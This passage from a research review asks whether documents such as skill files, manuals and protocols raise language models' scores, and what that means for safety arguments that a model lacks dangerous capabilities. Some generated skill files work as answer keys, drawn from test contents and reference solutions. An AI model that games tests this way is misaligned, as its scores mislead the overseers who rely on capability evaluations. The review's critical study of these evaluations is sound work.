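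Some files contained serious mistakes. One gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres and included a script to convert them, which made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. In another case, the model's file did better than the human-written one, but only because the model could inspect the app to be fixed while writing it. That file was closer to an answer key than a skill, because it listed the faulty parts and the items that the test would check.

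Tao and colleagues got a much better result in October 2026 by letting a model revise its files after seeing how they worked. Their system starts with a file of generic advice only. An agent attempts practice tasks with it, and a second agent, running the same model, studies the record of what went wrong. The second agent writes one or two revised files, tests them, and has a separate reviewer check each one before choosing which to keep. It can try up to four revisions per file. Its instructions for revising are also a skill file, which the system had already improved in the same way.

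GPT-6 Luna then attempted 83 SkillsBench tasks with each kind of file:

| Files | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the model before the task | 42.9% |
| Written by people | 56.4% |
| Optimised, with the original instructions for revising | 55.9% |
| Optimised, with the improved instructions | 60.7% |

The result is consistent with the earlier finding, because files written without practice were again slightly worse than no files. The results differ because the feedback changed. The sheets of rules in Ctx2Skill also improved much more through practice than when a model wrote them in one go.

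Besides feedback from failures, the revising agent had other help. Its instructions told it to read the tests for the practice tasks and to consult the reference solutions when needed. In one task, an agent has to export the parts of a 3D scene as separate files. During practice, the combined parts came out wrong. The revising agent read the program that had produced the correct answers and wrote a script that grouped and positioned the parts in the same way. With this script in the skill file, the agent passed all five test runs, after failing all five with the generic file.

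A model with access to the right answers can evidently turn them into a useful file. It is less clear how well the system would do on a job that has no working solution or automatic test.

The optimised files also lack some of what the human-written ones contain. On 13 tasks that GPT-6 Luna never solved without files, it scored 58.5% with the human-written files and 29.2% with the optimised ones. The optimised files made up for this on 19 tasks that the model never solved alone or with the human-written files, where it scored 30.5%. That comparison somewhat favours the optimised files, because the researchers selected these tasks for their zero scores in the other two conditions. The human-written files still did better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance.

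### The same knowledge in a different layout

Two skill files usually differ in both content and layout, so it is hard to tell which of these properties caused a difference in results. In *SkillJuror*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) varied only the layout. For each of 82 SkillsBench tasks, a model first combined the existing skill files into one flat file, then rearranged the same material into a short main document that pointed to supporting files. Automatic checks, with people reviewing doubtful cases, confirmed that the two versions contained the same commands, limits and requirements.

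GPT-5.4 attempted each task five times per condition. It passed 29.0% of the runs with no file, 42.0% with the flat file and 46.1% with the staged layout. The 4.1-point difference between the layouts has a margin of error of 6.0 points, so it could be zero. The staged layout did better on 23 tasks and worse on 15, and the two tied on 44.

The agent's behaviour changed more clearly. With the staged layout, it opened an average of 3.85 parts of the skill per run instead of 1.18. Part of that increase comes from the layout itself, because a flat file has little else to open. But the agent also went back to the skill later in the run, while checking and repairing its work. The last third of a run accounted for 15.5% of its reading and use of the skill, up from 8.5%.

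Returning to the guidance helped when a test gave quick feedback, but not when the difficulty lay elsewhere. In a task to reproduce code for a machine-learning method, a supporting file led the agent to run a test and watch its output, and the agent passed all five runs instead of none. In a task to find a planet's orbital period, the agent read and used more of the supporting files but still missed the required numerical precision.

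### New ability, reminder or ready-made script

A skill file can raise a score by teaching the model something new, by reminding it of something it knows, or by supplying part or all of the solution. Many of the largest gains in SkillsBench seem to come from the last two. The Log-Pearson Type III distribution, for example, is a standard method, so the models had almost certainly read about it in training. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks with the largest gains and found that the files often supplied working scripts, the right data source or the exact output format that the test checks.

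A score of zero without the file doesn't prove that the model lacked the ability. Each configuration attempted a task only three times without files. If its true chance of success were p, it would fail all three attempts with probability

(1 − p)³

which is still 5% when p is 63%. Three failures therefore rule out very little. Many more attempts without the file would be the simplest check, because a model that sometimes succeeds unaided already has the ability, even if it uses it unreliably.

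An experimenter could test whether the model only needed a reminder by replacing the file with a sentence that names the method. If "use the Log-Pearson Type III distribution" produced most of the gain, the model already knew the rest. Models can answer many questions from memory even in tests designed around documentation. The questions in *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) cover well-known Python libraries and are supposed to require the documentation, but models scored 0.56 to 0.68 out of 1 without seeing either the documentation or the code. Reading the code added 0.23 on average, and the documentation added only another 0.07.

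Removing the scripts and keeping the written instructions would test how much the scripts matter. SkillJuror provides weak evidence that they don't explain all of the improvement. GPT-5.4 passed 53 more runs with the flat file than with no file, but at most 34 of the 410 runs showed any use of a script or helper program. But the file still contained the scripts' code as text, so the agent could have copied it. A stricter test would use a new case that the script can't handle, since a model that has learned the procedure should be able to adapt it.

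Li and colleagues call for comparisons with irrelevant text of the same length, and with ordinary documentation in place of the procedure. Neither comparison would rule out recall, because the procedure itself would have to be new, as with the invented languages. An experimenter could change how a software library's functions work, write a skill file for the changed version, and give some agents only the instructions. If those agents could then solve tasks that no example in the file covers, and agents without the file could not in many attempts, they would have learned something from the file.

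## Procedures relevant to dangerous capabilities

The dangerous capabilities that developers test for are mostly specialised procedures in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Researchers can use harmless stand-ins, such as security exercises and everyday laboratory protocols, to study how well models learn such procedures from documents. Few of these studies compare a model's scores with and without the document, and those that do are small.

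### Security exercises with more and more guidance

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a player has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, which proves that the attempt worked. Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Don't Help*, reanalysed 180 runs in which an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 such exercises. It tried each exercise three times in each of four conditions, which differed only in the written guidance:

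| Guidance | Tokens | Runs passed, of 45 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal instructions | 591 | 35 (77.8%) | 20.1 minutes |
| Lessons from earlier attempts | 12,865 | 37 (82.2%) | 19.1 minutes |
| Curated procedures | 17,253 | 38 (84.4%) | 18.5 minutes |
| Both, with guides to using them | 36,001 | 39 (86.7%) | 17.1 minutes |

The pass rate rises with the amount of guidance, but 45 runs per condition are too few to show that the guidance caused the rise. With curated procedures, the agent passed three more runs than with minimal instructions, a difference of 6.7 points. If the runs are independent, the margin of error is

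1.96 × √(0.778 × 0.222 / 45 + 0.844 × 0.156 / 45) ≈ 0.16

or 16 points. The true effect could therefore be anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 23. For the fullest guidance, Chacko and colleagues give a range from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 24.6. That range includes zero, but it also includes the average gain of about 16 points in SkillsBench.

An experiment would need about 540 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 6.7 points. Even then, repeating the same 15 exercises would not show whether the result holds for other exercises.

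The high starting score is a separate problem. The agent failed only 10 of the 45 runs with minimal instructions, so a perfect document could have added at most 22 percentage points. With the fullest guidance, it failed six, or 40% fewer. The skill files in SkillsBench added more points but removed only about a quarter of failures. The 40% reduction may be due to chance, but it shows how a high starting score can hide a document's usefulness.

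Chacko and colleagues claim only that any effect was too small for their data to detect. They suggest that quick, precise feedback from the agent's tools gave it much of the help that a document would otherwise provide. This is plausible, but the high starting score would explain the result just as well. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could give an agent the same documents with slower or vaguer feedback, on exercises that it mostly fails without help.

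One exercise in the set was of that kind. The agent failed all three runs with minimal instructions, passed two of three with the curated procedures, and passed one of three with the fullest guidance. The lessons from earlier attempts had led it to use an unsuitable method. Three runs per condition are very weak evidence, but extra guidance also seems to have worsened performance on some SkillsBench tasks.

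### Laboratory protocols on paper

A laboratory protocol is a written procedure for an experiment. Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether models can understand, correct or adapt protocols unrelated to weapons. The models only write answers, and nobody carries out the experiments.

*Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding* (Poon, Goneos and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 20 methods that laboratories use to prepare genetic material for sequencing. For each method, a model had to work out the exact structure of the final product from the method's documents. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash each got three to five of the 20 right.

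The researchers also tested the models with only the name of each method. On average, the answers came closer to the correct structure, but the improvement was statistically significant only for Claude, and the models got fewer structures exactly right. The models had evidently already learned a good deal about these published methods, and the documents may have helped most with exact details.

In two further tasks, the models had to identify the components and reconstruct the steps in between. The documents raised the average score for all three systems on all four measures, but none of the 12 differences was significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The consistency suggests a small benefit, but the 12 results are not independent, because the measures overlap and all use the same 20 methods.

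GPT-5.6 Sol received more background reading, a general primer compiled from textbooks and review articles, along with worked examples from five other methods. Its score for identifying components rose from 0.83 to 0.88 out of 1, but its average scores for reconstructing the workflow fell slightly. The test covered only five methods, so the fall may be due to chance.

Still, the same weakness appears in 100 answers from ten systems that Poon and colleagues examined. Every answer had at least one error in the intermediate products and at least one in how the steps connect, but only 24 had a wrong operation or target. Some of these errors may be valid alternatives to the reference answer. The pattern resembles the test with invented word endings, where a model could handle each ending long before it could combine them.

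Finding mistakes is a different skill from following instructions, and one that a person with an imperfect protocol would need. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LabCompiler*, put one deliberate error into each of 2,000 biological protocols. They changed a parameter or material, deleted an important step, made two steps inconsistent, or made an instruction vague. The model had to identify the type of error and repair it. These are averages over the four types:

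| System | Error type identified | Repair score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.8% | 35.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.2% | 43.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9% | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in LabCompiler | 66.9% | 46.9 |
| The same, with troubleshooting notes | 77.6% | 54.0 |

LabCompiler makes the model propose a repair, check it against the original protocol and revise it, for up to 12 rounds. To produce the notes in the last row, the system tried to repair 400 other protocols, compared its attempts with the correct versions and stored what it had learned as text. The rise from 66.9% to 77.6% is therefore in-context learning.

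The notes also helped with 259 errors that student teams had made in their own protocols for a biology competition. Identification rose from 54.4% to 76.8%, so the benefit was not limited to artificial errors. The repair score rose less, from 45.8 to 55.5. Part of the gain in identification may have come from learning from the notes how the benchmark labels errors, which would not help with repairing them.

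Adapting a protocol to a new purpose requires more judgment. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), by four employees of the laboratory software company Benchling, contains 149 tasks based on changes that scientists made to published protocols during real work. Each model received the published protocol and could search the internet. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and eight other models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. The models were better at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence than at tasks where the answer depended on what an expert would consider the most likely explanation or the best approach. There is no human score for comparison, and Benchling chose difficult tasks.

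Scores on troubleshooting are similar. In *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), specialists inserted an error into a protocol and described the bad result it would cause, and the model had to find the error. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) reports that, with tools, Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.0% on these tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.0%. Tools raised the score in every family of models. The main tools are web search and running code, so some of that gain may come from reading more text.

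In another part of the benchmark, Laurent and colleagues found that models read a figure or table well when it was given to them, worse when they had to find it within a paper, and worse still when they had to find the paper. A test that requires the model to search can therefore underestimate how well the model would do for a user who supplies the right page.

In one chemistry case, the knowledge that models lacked was in a laboratory's records and not in any published text. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026), in *onepot-Bench 0*, asked 12 models to predict whether reactions in their company's laboratory had worked. With one exception, every model did worse on every class of reaction than a simple statistical model trained on the company's data. No model did significantly better than chance at choosing the better of two catalysts. More reasoning did not help much.

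The statistical model's success means that past results contain useful information that the language models did not have. An obvious next experiment would be to put a few hundred of those results into the context window, as in many-shot prompting. The company's data are private, so an outsider could not run this experiment with the same records.

### What documents leave out

Tacit knowledge is know-how that practitioners have but documents do not state. Some of it could be written down but has not been. Some is physical, such as a steady hand or an eye for when something looks wrong. A third kind is shared within a community. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports an argument by Collins and Thorne that scientists decide which papers to take seriously partly by talking in small groups of experts, and that language models cannot currently join these conversations.

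OpenAI has tested models on practical knowledge that someone could write down. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes unpublished multiple-choice questions about biological threats, meant to be answerable only by people who know others in the field or have tried the work themselves. Every model tested scored above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. Either models can infer much of this knowledge, or more of it is in print than the question writers thought. The multiple-choice format also makes the questions easier than problems in the lab.

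Models may help turn tacit knowledge into text. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues that a model can infer unstated rules from experts' decisions and put them into words for novices. This should work better for decisions than for physical skills. *BioAgent* (2026) gives an idea of how much human work physical skills require. The laboratory agent it describes acquired 20 skills for its first task using 180 demonstrations and 26 corrections, which took people six hours. For a second task, it needed 24 skills and could reuse 17 of them unchanged.

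The best evidence on how much written information helps people do physical laboratory work comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, about half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models of the time. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

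The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers planned an analysis that combined all the tasks. They estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

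Both groups rated online videos as more helpful than any model, probably because a video can show technique that is hard to describe. However, 55% of the people without models completed a task that relied heavily on hands-on technique, far more than the researchers had expected.

The trial measured people's performance, which could suffer if they misunderstood an answer or failed to ask the right question. It also used mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Both groups had the internet, so the comparison shows how much a model helps people who already have access to documents. Most of the experiments with manuals and grammars instead test how much a model improves when it is given documents.

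### Longer, slower and less complete

Most evidence that models learn from documents comes from tasks that are easier than a specialised procedure in at least one way:

| Task | Length | Feedback | What the document leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural in an enciphered language | Four steps | None | Nothing |
| Answer based on a manual in CL-bench | About 20 requirements | None | Very little |
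| Short program in Cangjie | Up to 15 turns | Almost immediate | The solution method, which models mostly know |
| Security exercise | About 20 minutes | Within seconds | The solution to the particular exercise |
| Laboratory procedure | Often several days | Often late | Hands-on technique and judgment |

In the invented languages, accuracy fell when a sentence needed several rules at once. Laboratory procedures are long, and they also involve slow feedback and incomplete documents, which the invented languages did not. Cybersecurity is much closer to ordinary programming, since an agent can act through text alone and learn quickly whether something worked. Results from programming should therefore carry over to cybersecurity better than to laboratory work. They should also carry over to the parts of biology and chemistry done on a computer, such as designing an experiment or analysing data.

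Length matters because small error rates add up. Suppose a procedure has 30 steps, all of them must be right, and the chance of getting each one right is 95%, independently of the others. The chance of completing it is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

so a model that looks nearly perfect on single steps fails four times out of five.

Checking changes this a great deal. Let p be the chance of getting a step right, and suppose that a check after each step catches a share d of the mistakes and allows one more try. If the second try has the same chance of success, the chance of getting past the step correctly becomes

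q = p + (1 − p) × d × p

With p = 0.95 and a check that catches every mistake, q is 0.9975 and the chance of completing all 30 steps is 93%. If the check catches only half the mistakes, the chance is 45%. This is one reason agents did much better in Cangjie when they could run their code. In a laboratory, an early mistake may not show for days, and by then the only remedy is to start again.

Starting again also works, if the person can afford it and can recognise a success. At 21% per attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

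1 − 0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.91

A model's repeated attempts at a task often share the same misunderstanding. On the protocol tasks of Sivakumar and colleagues, taking the best of ten answers raised Claude Opus 5 only from 59% to about 75% of the available credit. Achieving that gain in practice would also require someone who can pick out the best answer.

Assuming that mistakes are independent can also underestimate a model's chance of completing a long procedure. If mistakes cluster, as they did in CL-bench, that chance may be higher than 0.95³⁰, particularly if some steps tolerate small errors.

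Compounding also affects how much a document helps. If a document raises the chance of success on each step from 95% to 99%, the chance of completing 30 steps rises from 21% to 74%. A test of single steps would show a gain of only four percentage points, almost certainly too small to detect in an experiment the size of the cybersecurity study.

### What a failed test can support

Suppose a model fails a set of proxy tasks with nothing but the questions in its context window. The developer has then measured P(success | task; w), where w stands for the weights, and found it low. An inability argument needs a stronger result:

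the highest value of P(success | document, task; w), over all documents a user could obtain, is low

A model's failure without documents supports the argument only if no obtainable document, or combination of documents, would supply what the model lacks. The developer cannot test them all, so it needs a reason to think the untested ones would not help. How strong that reason can be depends on what the model lacks.

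A missing fact is the easiest gap to fill, because a user can find a published fact and paste it in, and models look things up fairly reliably when the right passage is in front of them. An inability argument is therefore very weak if it depends on a model not knowing a published fact. The argument is stronger if the fact is secret or nobody has established it yet, as with the outcomes in the company's private chemistry data, but it holds only as long as the information stays out of reach, which the developer may not control.

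A small set of rules is nearly as easy to supply. GPT-5 translated almost perfectly when given small grammars it had never seen. In specialised work, the missing rule is often a convention that experts take for granted. *Operon-S1* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Genoria AI, examined 12 wrong answers from a biomedical agent on a data-analysis benchmark. In five of them, the agent had the right value in its output but submitted one calculated under a different convention. A sentence naming the convention might have corrected these five answers.

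The argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability is stronger when the task needs many interacting rules, because models still make mistakes combining rules when all of them are in the context. A document can also state the wrong rule, although users can try several documents. Across 210 runs, Hou and colleagues found three cases where an agent got an answer wrong because it loaded a relevant skill file that was wrong or used another convention, and one case where it got an answer wrong because it skipped a relevant file.

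The evidence is most mixed on whether models can learn whole procedures from context. Some results suggest they cannot. The models in CL-bench solved fewer than a quarter of the tasks based on procedures, and background material did not improve workflow reconstruction for GPT-5.6 Sol. Small errors also compound over long procedures. But many of these scores come from single attempts with strict scoring and no feedback. Skill files, checking loops and notes from practice all raised scores without any change to the model.

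Such material is also easy to get for ordinary science. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers 163 free procedures for research tasks, but does not measure whether they improve results. A user could also have a stronger model rewrite a manual for a weaker one, as in Ctx2Skill.

An inability argument is strongest when a task requires tacit skill, because no text can supply manual dexterity. This reasoning applies to physical work but not to cybersecurity, where the agent can do everything itself. It also applies mainly to novices, since an experienced user already has the skill and may need only a fact or a rule from the model. Testing it requires trials with people, because a written test of the model doesn't measure what a person can do with the model's help. The trial by Hong and colleagues shows how large such trials must be to give a clear answer.

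A developer might reply that the document that fills the gap is dangerous, not the model. If a user could do the same thing with the document alone, the model adds nothing. This defence is reasonable, but it is no longer an inability argument. It needs evidence that compares users who have both the document and the model with users who have only the document. The model may still add a great deal, for example by finding the relevant rule in 500 pages or noticing that two steps contradict each other.

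Developers already vary some of the help they give a model in safety tests. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), testers gave a model problems involving genetic sequences both with and without specialised software. Varying the documents too would be a modest addition. Testers could supply the best published material an expert can find, first unchanged and then cut to the relevant passages or rewritten as a checklist. They could also let the model check its work and try again.

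If the model still fails with the documents in its context, the developer has a much stronger case, but only for that model and similar documents. If it succeeds, the tests without documents measured what the model remembered, and the developer needs another argument.
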